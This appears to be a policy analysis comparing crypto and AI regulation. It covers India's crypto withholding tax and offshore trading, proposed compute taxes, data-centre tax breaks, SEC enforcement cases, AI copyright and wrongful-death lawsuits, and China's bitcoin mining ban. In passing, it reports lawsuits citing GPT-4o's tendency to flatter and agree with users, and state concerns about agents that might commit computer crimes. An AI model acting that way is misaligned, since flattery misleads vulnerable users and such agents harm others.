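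Gautam's estimate starts with $52 million a day of trading by Indians on Binance. He scales this up to $87 million for all foreign exchanges, because Binance received about 60 percent of Indian visits to such sites, and multiplies by 458 days. His data on Indians' Binance trades start only in May 2023, so he applies a later figure to the first ten months. He also converts dollars at 88 rupees each, although the rate never went much above 83 in that period, which inflates his rupee totals.

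His test of cause and effect compares Indians on Indian exchanges with Indians on foreign ones, so it double-counts the people who left, as in the worked example of leakage.

*Taxation of Digital Assets in India* (2025) gives the largest figures. It puts Indians' trading on foreign exchanges at 4.88 trillion rupees (about $57 billion) in the year to October 2025, up 85 percent on the year before, and the withholding tax not collected since July 2022 at 110 billion rupees (about $1.3 billion). Singh (2025), in *Indian Crypto Tax Rules Push 90% Trading Offshore, Costing Government Billions*, describes the paper as backed by CoinDCX, one of India's biggest exchanges.

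This estimate relies on advertisements that people post on Binance to sell coins for rupees. For each seller, the researchers multiplied the number of completed trades by the average of the smallest and largest order the seller would accept. The result was 31 times the figure Binance had published for part of 2023, so they divided everything by 31. Gautam and Sharma used nearly the same method, checked it against nearly the same months, and got a result 6.7 times too high. Because the two corrections differ so much, the estimate could easily be several times too large or too small.

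The forecasts are even weaker. Gautam and Sharma ran their simulated market-maker for 18 months and found that the government would collect 32 times as much tax from that one trader at a rate of 0.01 percent as at 1 percent. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* then uses this 32-fold increase as a measure of how much India's whole market would grow if the rate were cut.

Calling the missing 1 percent "lost revenue" is also misleading, because it is a prepayment and the government would have had to credit or refund much of it. Frequent traders could not have made nearly as many trades if they had paid it. The revenue at stake is the 30 percent tax on profits. *Taxation of Digital Assets in India* estimates that loss at about 360 billion rupees, assuming that a tenth of all foreign trading volume was profit.

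Surabhi's *Virtual digital assets* (2025) cites a finance minister's statement to Parliament that exchanges withheld 2.2 billion rupees in tax in the nine months to March 2023, 3.6 billion the next year and 5.1 billion (about $60 million) in the year to March 2025. The tax is 1 percent of each sale, so taxed sales in that last year were worth about $6 billion. The Ministry of Finance's *Income Tax on VDA & Crypto Currency Income* (2025) gives the tax on profits as 2.7 billion rupees in the first year and 4.4 billion in the second.

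In the second year, the tax people paid on profits came to about 1.2 percent of the value of taxed sales, well below the 3 percent behind the estimate of 360 billion rupees. Withholding 1 percent was therefore about right for the average seller and ruinous only for frequent sellers.

The ministry told Parliament that it had not estimated the lost revenue, but documents that Reuters saw in July 2026 suggest that tax evasion is common. Outlook Business' *RBI, tax department push for tighter crypto curbs amid policy delay* reports that fewer than a quarter of the 645,000 people who traded crypto in the first tax year declared it in their returns. The department could identify these people, so moving abroad was not the only way they avoided the tax.

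Nobody can calculate a leakage rate from this evidence, because no study has reliable figures on how much Indians traded on foreign exchanges before 2022. The size of the market is also uncertain. Gautam and Sharma estimated in 2024 that Indians held $13.4 billion of crypto on exchanges, 9 percent of it on exchanges in India. The tax department's estimate for May 2026 was $2.1 billion, according to a Reuters story in GDN Online. The department may have counted only the holdings it can see on registered platforms.

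### Blocking nine foreign exchanges

On 28 December 2023 India's Financial Intelligence Unit, which polices money laundering, asked the information technology ministry to block the websites of nine foreign crypto exchanges that had not registered with the unit, including Binance, KuCoin and Kraken. Internet providers blocked the sites on 12 January 2024. Apple and Google also removed the exchanges' apps from their Indian stores.

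Some small customers returned to Indian exchanges. The number of depositors rose from 21 percent of its level before the tax to 43 percent, though much of that increase came in the two weeks between the announcement and the block. The amount they deposited rose only from 5 percent of its earlier level to 11 percent, so the big traders mostly stayed away. On Binance, sales of coins for rupees between individuals dipped by 5 percent and then rose to almost five times their earlier level by the end of March. Part of that rise was due to a worldwide boom, since bitcoin hit a record price that month. But the block did not keep people off Binance for long, because anyone with a VPN could get round it.

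*Taxation of Digital Assets in India* found that Indian visits to the nine blocked sites had grown by 57 percent since January 2024, compared with 21 percent for Indian exchanges. Withholding receipts rose by 41 percent in the first full tax year after the block. But by the report's count, global trading roughly quadrupled between 2023 and late 2024, so Indian exchanges don't seem to have gained much market share.

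The block did better at bringing foreign exchanges under supervision. KuCoin and Binance registered in 2024, and Binance paid a fine of about $2.25 million. By March 2025 the unit had 49 registered platforms, four of them foreign, according to KoinX's *India Crypto Tax Statistics for 2026*. To operate in India, platforms must register, identify their customers and report suspicious transactions. The two exchanges accepted these terms to regain their Indian customers, much as OpenAI accepted the Italian regulator's terms to restore ChatGPT there.

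Those terms did not include the tax. KuCoin began to withhold the 1 percent in March 2024, but Binance registered without doing so, according to ThePrint. The Ministry of Finance's *Action against Illegal Offshore Cryptocurrency Platforms* (2025) states explicitly that the rule covers foreign platforms if the income is taxable in India. But in December 2025 the minister admitted that some foreign exchanges were not complying. India had the most leverage over Binance while the exchange's site was blocked, and it could have made withholding a condition of Binance's return.

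Indonesia tried to use its tax to draw trading back to domestic platforms. Since August 2025 it has taken 0.21 percent of each trade on a domestic platform and 1 percent on a foreign one. India's tax creates the opposite incentive, since an Indian who trades on a foreign exchange that ignores the rule pays nothing up front. But Indonesia still depends on the foreign platform or the customer to pay the 1 percent.

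### The tax in 2026

India's new income tax law, which took effect in April 2026, kept both the 1 percent deduction on crypto trades and the ban on offsetting losses. Executives and a tax adviser were still complaining about the deduction at a conference in Mumbai on 27 October, and the adviser said it could be out of proportion to a frequent trader's profits (Business Standard's *Crypto industry leaders flag tax hurdles, seek regulatory clarity in India* (2026)). The next obvious chance for a change is the February 2027 budget.

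The government now has a better way to get information, because platforms have had to send the tax department details of their customers' transactions since 1 April 2026 (TaxGuru, *Challenges in taxation of Virtual Digital Assets*, 2026). Detailed guidance followed in July, using an international standard that should let tax authorities swap records. According to IANS's *CBDT issues guidance note on crypto tax to be paid in India* (2026), the guidance covers foreign exchanges operating in India and adds no tax for investors.

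One official purpose of the 1 percent withholding was to leave a record of each trade. If exchanges report the trades anyway, withholding adds little information and still locks up traders' money. It does collect tax from people who would otherwise not pay, which matters when three quarters of traders don't declare their trades. A rate of 0.1 percent would collect less from them but drive away fewer traders.

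### Taxing miners' electricity

Governments have also tried to tax bitcoin miners through their electricity use. In March 2023, President Biden's budget proposed a 30 percent excise tax on the cost of the electricity miners use, phased in over three years. He proposed it again a year later, but Congress did not pass it either time.

Kazakhstan did adopt such a tax. From January 2022 miners paid 1 tenge per kilowatt-hour, about a fifth of a US cent. The government then raised the rate to as much as 25 tenge, depending on what the miner paid for power. At the top rate, the tax could double the cost of electricity, which is a miner's largest running cost. Many miners left Kazakhstan in 2022, but the government was also rationing power and raiding illegal mines, so it is unclear how many left because of the tax.

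### Taxes on AI revenue, tokens and compute

Some of the best-known proposals to tax AI come from the industry. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in an interview with the news site Axios that the government might take about 3 percent of the revenue whenever someone pays to use a model. That October Anthropic published a list of policy options for an economy in which AI displaces workers, including taxes on compute and on tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines.

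These taxes differ in how easily a company can escape them. A developer could avoid a tax on training by training its model in another country with enough chips, but it could avoid a tax on revenue from domestic customers only by giving up those customers. Chicago already taxes cloud computing based on the customer's location. Businesses in the city pay tax on the computing they rent, wherever the machines are, and the city raised the rate from 11 to 15 percent in January 2026.

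France and Britain similarly tax the digital revenue that large companies earn from local users. Foreign governments can push back, though. Canada dropped its version in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Sanders's tax would have a different problem, because a tax office would have to decide which job losses a machine had caused.

A flat tax per token would also raise the prices of cheap models by a larger percentage than those of expensive ones. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens would add 1 percent to the price of a model that costs $10 per million, but would double the price of one that costs 10 cents. Cheap models are the easiest to replace with an open-weight model.

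A tax on revenue could repeat the mistake of India's withholding, because it ignores profit. Suppose a start-up buys $95 of model use from a developer and resells it in its own product for $100. A 3 percent tax on both sales takes $2.85 from the developer and $3 from the start-up, which is 60 percent of the start-up's margin. A value-added tax avoids this by letting each company deduct the tax its suppliers paid. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work Anthropic's list drew on, also favour taxes on consumption as the main source of revenue if AI displaces a lot of labour.

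India's experience is a poor guide to taxing computing in one respect, because India was trying to collect from millions of people who could hide behind a VPN. Only a few dozen companies train large models, and their auditors, investors and offices make them harder to hide. A government could tax its own developers on computing they do abroad, as long as they remained under its jurisdiction.

### What a 10 percent compute tax would add

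Training a model on 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run costs $600 million, and a 10 percent tax on compute would add $60 million.

The developer could rent the same chips abroad. Suppose a foreign data centre charges 6 percent more because large blocks of chips are scarce there, and moving the data and securing the site costs $10 million. Going abroad then adds $46 million in costs but avoids the tax, which saves the developer $14 million overall. With these numbers, leaving saves money whenever the tax is above about 7.7 percent. If the move also delays the model by a month, and the developer values that month at $50 million, the threshold rises to 16 percent.

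A developer that owns its data centre has already paid for its chips. Training abroad would mean spending about $636 million on rented ones to avoid a $60 million tax, so it will stay. For its next data centre, if 100,000 chips run all year at the same price, the tax comes to about $220 million a year, or $1.1 billion over five years. That is probably too high, because rental prices fall as chips age, but the tax is still enough to affect where a company builds.

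A tax on electricity would do much less. With cooling, each chip might draw 1.4 kilowatts, so the run uses about 336 million kilowatt-hours. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs $20 million. Biden's proposed 30 percent excise would add $6 million, or 1 percent of the run's total cost, though it would have hurt a bitcoin miner badly.

A 10 percent compute tax also wouldn't slow training much, even if nobody could escape it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 30 percent a year, so the tax would cancel out four or five months of that growth. A 10 percent tax might satisfy a government that wants revenue from AI, but one that wants to hold back large training runs would need a much higher rate, and so a much stronger way to stop developers from moving those runs abroad.

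### State tax breaks for data centres

American states have mostly competed to tax data centres less. More than 30 of them exempt servers and other equipment from sales tax, and the cost has grown with the AI boom. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up about $1.6 billion in tax revenue in the 2025 fiscal year. In 2019 its legislature's audit commission estimated that 90 percent of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. Even if the true share is half that, a state that withdraws its exemption while its neighbours keep theirs will lose much of its future construction to them.

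Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to pause new tax exemptions for data centres for two years, and Ohio's voted in 2025 to end its exemption, but both governors vetoed the changes. Minnesota compromised in 2025, ending the tax break on electricity for the largest data centres while extending the one on equipment to 35 years. In February 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed a two-year pause on new tax breaks.

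A state has more freedom to tax the data centres it already has. The buildings can't move, and their owners replace the servers every few years, so a state that ended the exemption for existing sites would collect sales tax at each replacement without driving out anything already built. But companies choosing their next site would notice that the state had changed the terms after they had built, which is probably why Minnesota combined its withdrawal with a longer promise.

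A state could also attach conditions to the tax break, such as requiring data centres to supply their own power or report how much water they use. Neither condition would regulate the models trained there, and a developer that disliked the conditions could go to a state that imposed none.

### The charge on chips sold to China

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China, in return for export licences. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the deal was open to legal challenge.

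On 14 January 2026, President Trump put a 25 percent tariff on imports of a narrow group of advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, and exempted those for use in American data centres. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the licence terms require a laboratory in the United States to test them before they go to China. Chips for Chinese buyers therefore enter the United States first and are subject to the tariff. The tariff is based on a 1962 trade law on national security, which is separate from the emergency powers that the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 could not be used to impose tariffs.

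Nvidia cannot avoid the charge by shipping straight from Taiwan, because it would lose the licence. Binance, by contrast, could let Indians trade without withholding the tax. The charge's weak point is demand, since Chinese companies can buy from Huawei or rent chips in other countries, and Beijing has discouraged them from buying American ones. Nvidia told investors in February 2026 that it had not yet earned any revenue from H200 sales to China.

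The charge also gives Washington a reason to approve more sales, because the Treasury earns more when more chips go to China. Officials restrict these chips because they worry about what China's military and AI developers could do with them, and a 25 percent tariff does not make the chips any less useful to either group.

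## Rules made by lawsuits: crypto tokens and AI companies

From 2017 until early 2025, the SEC governed crypto tokens mostly by suing firms one at a time instead of writing rules first, a practice critics call regulation by enforcement. Under this approach, a company may learn a rule only when a judge decides it broke that rule, whereas a tax has to be written down before anyone owes it. AI companies now face a similar mass of lawsuits, but authors, families and states have filed most of them, so no single election can end them all.

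### How a lawsuit makes a rule

A plaintiff argues that a word in an existing law, such as "security" or "copy", covers something new. If a trial judge agrees, the ruling binds only the two sides, and another judge in the same court can decide the opposite. An appeals court's ruling binds the trial judges in its region, and only the Supreme Court can resolve a question of federal law for the whole country. Most cases settle earlier, which leaves the legal question open but shows other companies roughly what the conduct costs.

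Companies often change course before a court rules. In December 2020 the SEC sued Ripple, a San Francisco payments company, over its sales of a token called XRP. Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, was not a party to the case, but it suspended trading in XRP the next month. It allowed trading again in July 2023, within hours of a ruling that partly favoured Ripple. The complaint alone had kept XRP off the exchange for two and a half years, while people in other countries went on trading it.

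### The Howey test

Two statutes from 1933 and 1934 require anyone who sells a security to the public to register it with the SEC and disclose finances and risks, unless an exemption applies. The definition of a security covers shares, bonds and "investment contracts", a term Congress did not define.

The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in a case about orange groves. The Howey company sold the public small strips of a Florida citrus grove, usually 1.33 acres or less, and offered a ten-year contract under which a sister company would tend the trees (LexPlug's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. W. J. Howey Co. et al*). The buyers were mostly hotel guests with no experience of growing fruit. The justices held that the company was really selling an investment, and set a test that has four parts when lawyers write it out:

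1. A person invests money.
2. The money goes into a common enterprise, so that investors share their fortunes with each other or with the promoter.
3. The person expects a profit.
4. The profit is to come from other people's efforts.

According to the official summary in U.S. Reports, it makes no difference whether the enterprise is speculative or whether buyers get a formal certificate. It also did not help Howey that some buyers had turned down the service contract, because the 1933 statute bars unregistered offers as well as sales.

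Ripple's sales of XRP to hedge funds and other institutions show how the test applies to a token. On 13 July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres ruled that Ripple had sold these buyers an unregistered security, in sales worth about $728 million (Cryptometer's *SEC vs. Ripple Is Finally Over*). The institutions had paid money. Ripple had pooled it and spent it on building uses for XRP, and every buyer's coins rose or fell in value together, which made a common enterprise. Ripple's marketing had linked the price of XRP to the company's own work, so buyers expected a profit from Ripple's efforts. Some had also agreed not to resell for a time, which would make little sense for someone who wanted a currency to spend.

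Ripple had also sold about $757 million of XRP on exchanges through trading programs. Exchanges match buyers and sellers anonymously, so a buyer could not know whether the money went to Ripple or to another seller. Torres ruled that these buyers had no reason to expect profits from Ripple's efforts, so Ripple had not sold them a security. Under her ruling, Ripple had sold the same token legally to one group of buyers and illegally to another during the same years.

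If the law is meant to protect ordinary investors, the result looks backwards, because it protected hedge funds but not the public. Within three weeks, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court declined to follow Torres's distinction in a case against another token company, Terraform Labs. By August 2024 several other federal judges had ruled on token sales, and some had contradicted her (Fortune (2024)).

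### Did companies know the rules?

Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to January 2025, said that the vast majority of tokens were securities and that existing law was clear enough. The government had read the statutes this broadly long before crypto. In a Supreme Court brief about a payphone investment scheme, the Justice Department stressed that Congress had meant to regulate investments whatever they were called, and that the Howey test was flexible by design. In July 2017, the SEC published a report warning that tokens could be securities. Judge Torres rejected Ripple's claim that it had lacked fair notice about its sales to institutions.

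The industry replied that nobody could predict the test's result. Lawyers at Winston & Strawn pointed out that courts word the last part of the test differently. The 1946 opinion required profits to come "solely" from others' efforts, and many later judges have accepted less. *Why the Common Enterprise Test Lacks a Common Definition* explains that courts also disagree about what a common enterprise is. SEC officials had also given mixed signals. One said in a 2018 speech that sales of ether were not securities transactions, but Gensler later refused to tell Congress whether ether was a security.

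Coinbase asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for tokens. The SEC refused, and in January 2025 a federal appeals court ordered it to explain the refusal properly but did not order it to write any rules.

Each side seems right about a different kind of sale. A company that sold tokens to raise money, and told buyers that its work would push up the price, had good reason to expect the Howey test to apply. The law was much less clear on resale between strangers on an exchange, and the SEC's cases against the exchanges depended on that question. No appeals court decided it before the agency dropped those cases, and the CLARITY Act, which would have answered it, failed in the Senate.

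### How the three cases ended

Ripple's case lasted more than four and a half years. In August 2024 Torres fined the company $125,035,150, far below the nearly $2 billion the SEC had wanted. She refused to make Ripple hand over its profits because the SEC had not proved that investors lost money. But she permanently barred the company from breaking the registration rules again (Fenwick). Both sides appealed.

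After the presidency changed hands, the SEC's new leadership and Ripple agreed to cut the fine to $50 million if Torres lifted her order. She refused, and told them they could drop their appeals or pursue them (PYMNTS's *Ripple and SEC End Legal Battle by Dropping Appeals*). Both sides dropped their appeals on 7 August 2025, so Ripple paid two and a half times what the SEC had agreed to accept.

Coinbase faced much lighter consequences. The SEC sued it on 6 June 2023 for running an unregistered exchange, broker and clearing agency. In March 2024 the judge dismissed one part of the case and let the rest proceed, and in January 2025 she allowed an early appeal (Charltons Quantum's *US SEC Dismisses Civil Enforcement Action Against Coinbase Amid Crypto Regulatory Shift*). The SEC dropped the case on 27 February 2025, before the appeals court ruled. Its acting chairman, Mark Uyeda, said the agency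 had mostly expressed its views on crypto through enforcement, without engaging the public (FX News Group's *SEC confirms dismissal of lawsuit against Coinbase*). The SEC cannot refile the case. According to Coinbase's chief executive, the company paid no fine and changed nothing about its business (Advisor Perspectives (2025)).

In *Grayscale v. SEC*, a crypto company sued the regulator for refusing to allow a fund that holds bitcoin and trades on a stock exchange. Investors had wanted such a fund since 2013, but the SEC had rejected every application (Baker McKenzie (2023)). It required the stock exchange to be able to detect manipulation, usually by sharing information with a regulated market of significant size. In 2021 and 2022, it allowed funds that held bitcoin futures, which are contracts on bitcoin's future price, because a regulated exchange in Chicago monitored that market. Grayscale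 argued that this monitoring would also protect its own fund, since futures prices track bitcoin's price almost perfectly.

A federal appeals court ruled for Grayscale on 29 August 2023, finding the SEC's rejection of its fund arbitrary because the agency had not explained why it treated similar products differently (Justia's *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. SEC* (2023)). The court left the SEC's test in place, so the agency could have tried to reject the fund again for better reasons (Jones Day's *Grayscale Scores Win Against the SEC* (2023)). Instead, the SEC approved Grayscale's fund and ten others on 10 January 2024 by three votes to two, and Gensler cited the ruling as his reason.

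### Tokens and firms that left

There is little evidence on how much activity the SEC's lawsuits pushed abroad. Feinstein and Werbach's estimates for 23 major American actions were too imprecise to rule out a wide range of effects, and their data end before the SEC's busiest years of crypto enforcement.

Individual companies' decisions are easier to check. In February 2023 the exchange Kraken paid $30 million to settle SEC charges over staking, a service that lets customers earn rewards by committing coins to help run a blockchain. It closed the service to Americans but kept it open elsewhere. In June 2023, days after the SEC named Solana, Cardano and Polygon as securities in its complaints against Binance and Coinbase, the trading app Robinhood dropped all three. Coinbase kept them and fought the SEC in court, so Americans who wanted Solana could switch apps.

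The venture capital firm Electric Capital estimates that the American share of the world's crypto developers fell from 38 percent in 2015 to 19 percent in 2024. The decline began before the SEC's campaign, so the campaign can't explain the trend, and a falling share mostly means that other countries added developers faster. Dragonfly, another investor, estimated that Americans missed between $1.8 billion and $2.6 billion from 2020 to 2024 in eleven free distributions of new tokens that excluded them. Both firms invest in crypto and had a stake in the argument. Dragonfly's figure also measures what Americans missed, not leakage.

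### Copyright suits and training data

Most lawsuits against AI developers so far have been about what they copied to train their models. American law allows people to use copyrighted work without permission when the use is fair. Judges decide whether a use is fair by weighing four factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that as of 5 November 2026 courts had not settled whether training is fair use.

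The largest payment came from Anthropic. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued it in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, on copyrighted books was lawful, but that downloading millions of books from pirate websites was not. He then let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners. The law normally sets damages of at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. With about 482,000 books in the case, Anthropic faced damages of at least $360 million and in theory more than $70 billion.

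Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, by which time copyright owners had filed claims for about 91 percent of the books (Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026)). According to the official site, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments were scheduled for the week of 23 November, at about 70 percent of each award.

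The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. It did not require the company to withdraw or retrain any model, and it does not protect Anthropic from suits over future copying or over what Claude writes. In 2024 Anthropic had started buying printed books in bulk and scanning them, which Alsup held to be lawful. So the case gave developers a strong reason to pay for their copies but little reason to train on fewer books. Anthropic announced $13 billion of new investment in September 2025, the same month it filed the settlement.

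Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*. Both developers won on training, so PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) overstates the difference by describing the rulings as opposite. The judges did differ in their reasoning. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing books, but the plaintiffs had brought him too little evidence of that. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out that each ruling rests on its own facts.

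The first appeals ruling went against an AI company, Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, to train a rival search tool. The trial court found that Ross had harmed both the market for legal research and a potential market for AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data to train its own search tools (Ballard Spahr (2025)). The appeals court upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. It called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it did not concern generative AI, but copyright lawyers expect plaintiffs to try its reasoning on chatbots almost immediately (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

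Lawsuits by music companies led to the largest changes to products. The major record labels sued the song generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. When Udio settled with Universal Music in October 2025, it stopped users from downloading songs and agreed to build a new service on licensed music. Suno settled with Warner Music the next month and agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026. A few record companies own much of the music that a song generator needs, so they could demand larger changes than half a million separate book owners could.

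### Harm suits and product design

Families have brought the most serious claims against chatbot makers. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had many teenage users. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, claiming that its chatbot had drawn him into an abusive relationship. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech.

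Character.AI gave users under 18 a more restricted model in December 2024 and barred them from open-ended chats in November 2025. Lawsuits were only part of the pressure. When it announced the 2025 change, the company cited news reports and questions from regulators, and senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors. In January 2026, the company agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

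On 12 October 2026 Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, and the lawsuits seem to be only part of the reason. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), blames "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". But the company had more than $50 million of debt and told the court that high development costs had caused its failure, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. A filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) lists high costs first, then potential liabilities and "regulatory engagement". Google had also hired away the founders in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, in a deal worth a reported $2.7 billion.

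Character.ai's chatbot may keep running after the company that made it is gone. A company called Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, and the sale includes 21 million user accounts (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

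Forty attorneys general had warned the bankruptcy court in October that a buyer could reverse the company's limits on minors, which it had adopted voluntarily (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026)). They reserved the right to object, and the court is due to hold a hearing on the sale in December.

OpenAI has made changes too. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within a week OpenAI promised parental controls, and it launched them in September. In January 2026 it began estimating users' ages to treat likely minors differently. In February it withdrew GPT-4o, whose tendency to flatter and agree with users figured in several of the suits. OpenAI said this was because few people still chose it, and the newer models that replaced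 it were more capable.

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for a death. A San Francisco judge is handling many of the California cases together. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published on 1 December 2026, describes families still waiting to learn whether the law can hold a developer responsible. The lawsuits led to the product changes before anyone had won in court.

### State attorneys general

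Eight states sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026. They used the same outside lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages. The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when it knew they could encourage suicide, violence and delusions, and of collecting children's data without proper consent (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, and Oregon sued in November (Campbell 2026, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*).

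The states are relying mainly on general laws against deceiving consumers. They had just used these laws against Meta, which settled with them in August over teenagers' use of social media. Such laws suit a state that has no AI statute, because it only has to compare what a company promised with what it did. A company that is sued openly can answer in court, so an attorney general who sues also avoids the problem in *NRA v. Vullo*, where an official allegedly threatened companies in private.

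The weakness of deception laws is that a company can comply by promising less. In September 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sells AI tools to hospitals, after questioning its claims about how rarely its product made errors. Pieces agreed to describe the product's accuracy and risks more fully, but it paid no penalty and did not have to make the product more accurate.

The October suits are too recent to have changed anything at OpenAI that outsiders can see.

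### What an election can end

The crypto record mostly supports the claim that rules resting on one agency's lawsuits end when the government changes. The SEC dropped its cases against Coinbase, Kraken and Binance within about four months of President Trump's inauguration. In July 2025 its new chairman, Paul Atkins, said that most crypto-assets were not securities, the opposite of Gensler's view. Congress had not changed the legal definition of a security. Companies began to act before the inauguration. Robinhood restored Solana and Cardano and added XRP in November 2024, about a week after the election. Kraken reopened staking to customers in 39 states the following January.

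A final judgment is harder to undo, as Ripple found. A court ruling against an agency can also last. The bitcoin funds that followed Grayscale's win were still trading after the SEC's leadership changed. In *Van Loon v. Treasury*, another appeals court stopped the Treasury from extending its sanctions powers to software with no owner. A change of administration mainly ends the cases that no judge has decided, along with the caution those cases had caused in others.

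States can also sue when federal agencies stop. Oregon sued Coinbase in April 2025, two months after the SEC dropped its own case, and accused it of selling unregistered securities under state law. States already lead in AI, and attorneys general of both parties signed the Character.AI notice, so a change of president would do little to stop them. Congress could stop them by passing a law that overrides state claims.

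Private suits don't depend on who is president either, but they can end in other ways. Most settle, and the plaintiffs then have only the say over the company's conduct that the settlement gives them. Bankruptcy pauses private suits against a company but generally lets states keep enforcing consumer and safety laws. It also lets a buyer take the business free of many old claims, so people whose claims are unsettled are left to share the sale money. Congress can block private suits by statute, as it did in 2005 for most suits that blamed gun makers for crimes committed with their guns. AI developers have good reason to ask for similar protection, though the new Democratic majorities make Congress less likely to grant it before 2029.

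### Can a lawsuit limit how capable a model is?

So far, lawsuits have changed where developers get data, who may use a chatbot and what companies say about it, but there is no clear case of a lawsuit leading a developer to train a weaker model. This is partly because a plaintiff generally needs an actual or imminent injury that a judge can trace to something the defendant did. Training a more capable model injures nobody by itself, so the plaintiff must sue over the copying that came before or the product that came after. It is also far cheaper for a developer to buy its books or shut out minors than to fall behind its rivals.

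Regulators have sometimes acted against AI models because of how their training data was obtained. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the face-recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. A judge could in principle order something similar in a copyright case, which would be a real threat to a frontier developer. Anthropic avoided that risk by settling, and probably paid part of the $1.5 billion for that reason.

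The attorneys general of Delaware and California came closer to influencing capability in October 2025. OpenAI needed their approval to reorganise, because a charity controlled it and state officials police charities. They agreed not to oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions, including that a safety committee under the charity's board could stop the release of a model. Neither official sued, but their leverage came from their power to do so. The condition covers release, not training, and works only if the committee is willing to use its power. It also arose from a corporate history that few other developers share.

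Iowa's complaint against OpenAI contains a separate count over how the company tested autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, and worry about agents that commit computer crimes. Such a claim gets closer to a developer's internal decisions than copyright or child-safety suits do, because testing happens before customers see a product. If Iowa wins, developers would have to take more care over where they run their agents and what those agents can access, but they could still make the agents as capable as they liked.

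## Bans where the machines run: bitcoin mines and data centres

Besides suing AI developers, governments can use their control of land, electricity and building permits to stop the machines that train their models. China used the same powers against bitcoin mining in 2021. It had more mining than any other country, so its ban is the best available test of whether closing the buildings that house an activity ends it or moves it elsewhere.

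### The fall and the recovery

The Chinese government announced the ban in May 2021. Its official reason was to burn less coal, but Estecahandy (2023), in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan*, notes that coal was also getting expensive and that Beijing was tightening its control over electronic payments. In Sichuan, a province with plentiful hydropower, 26 large mines had to close. Industry analysts estimated that more than 70 percent of China's mining capacity went offline in one week of June, as Mellor (2021) reported in *Is China’s Bitcoin crackdown cutting mining’s emissions—or shifting them somewhere else?*

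The Bitcoin network's hash rate fell by 38 percent that month. It was lowest on 27 June, at 57 exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses. The network recovered from the loss of its largest host in about six months. By 21 December its hash rate was back at 194 EH/s, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 EH/s.

A research centre at the University of Cambridge mapped bitcoin mining by country from September 2019 to January 2022. Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China’s bitcoin mining exodus*, put China's share at 75.5 percent at the start of that period and 46 percent in April 2021, just before the ban. Chinese mining probably stayed level between those dates while other countries added machines. The network's computing power grew from roughly 90 EH/s to about 150, and 75 percent of the first figure is nearly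 the same as 46 percent of the second. Cambridge also added an American-focused group of miners to its sample in February 2021, which could have lowered China's measured share, according to The Block's *Data supports notion that China's bitcoin mining dominance faded*.

After the ban, Cambridge recorded no mining in China in July and August 2021, then 22 percent of the world total in September and 21 percent in January 2022. The American share rose from 17 percent in April 2021 to 38 percent in January 2022.

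### Counting miners who hide

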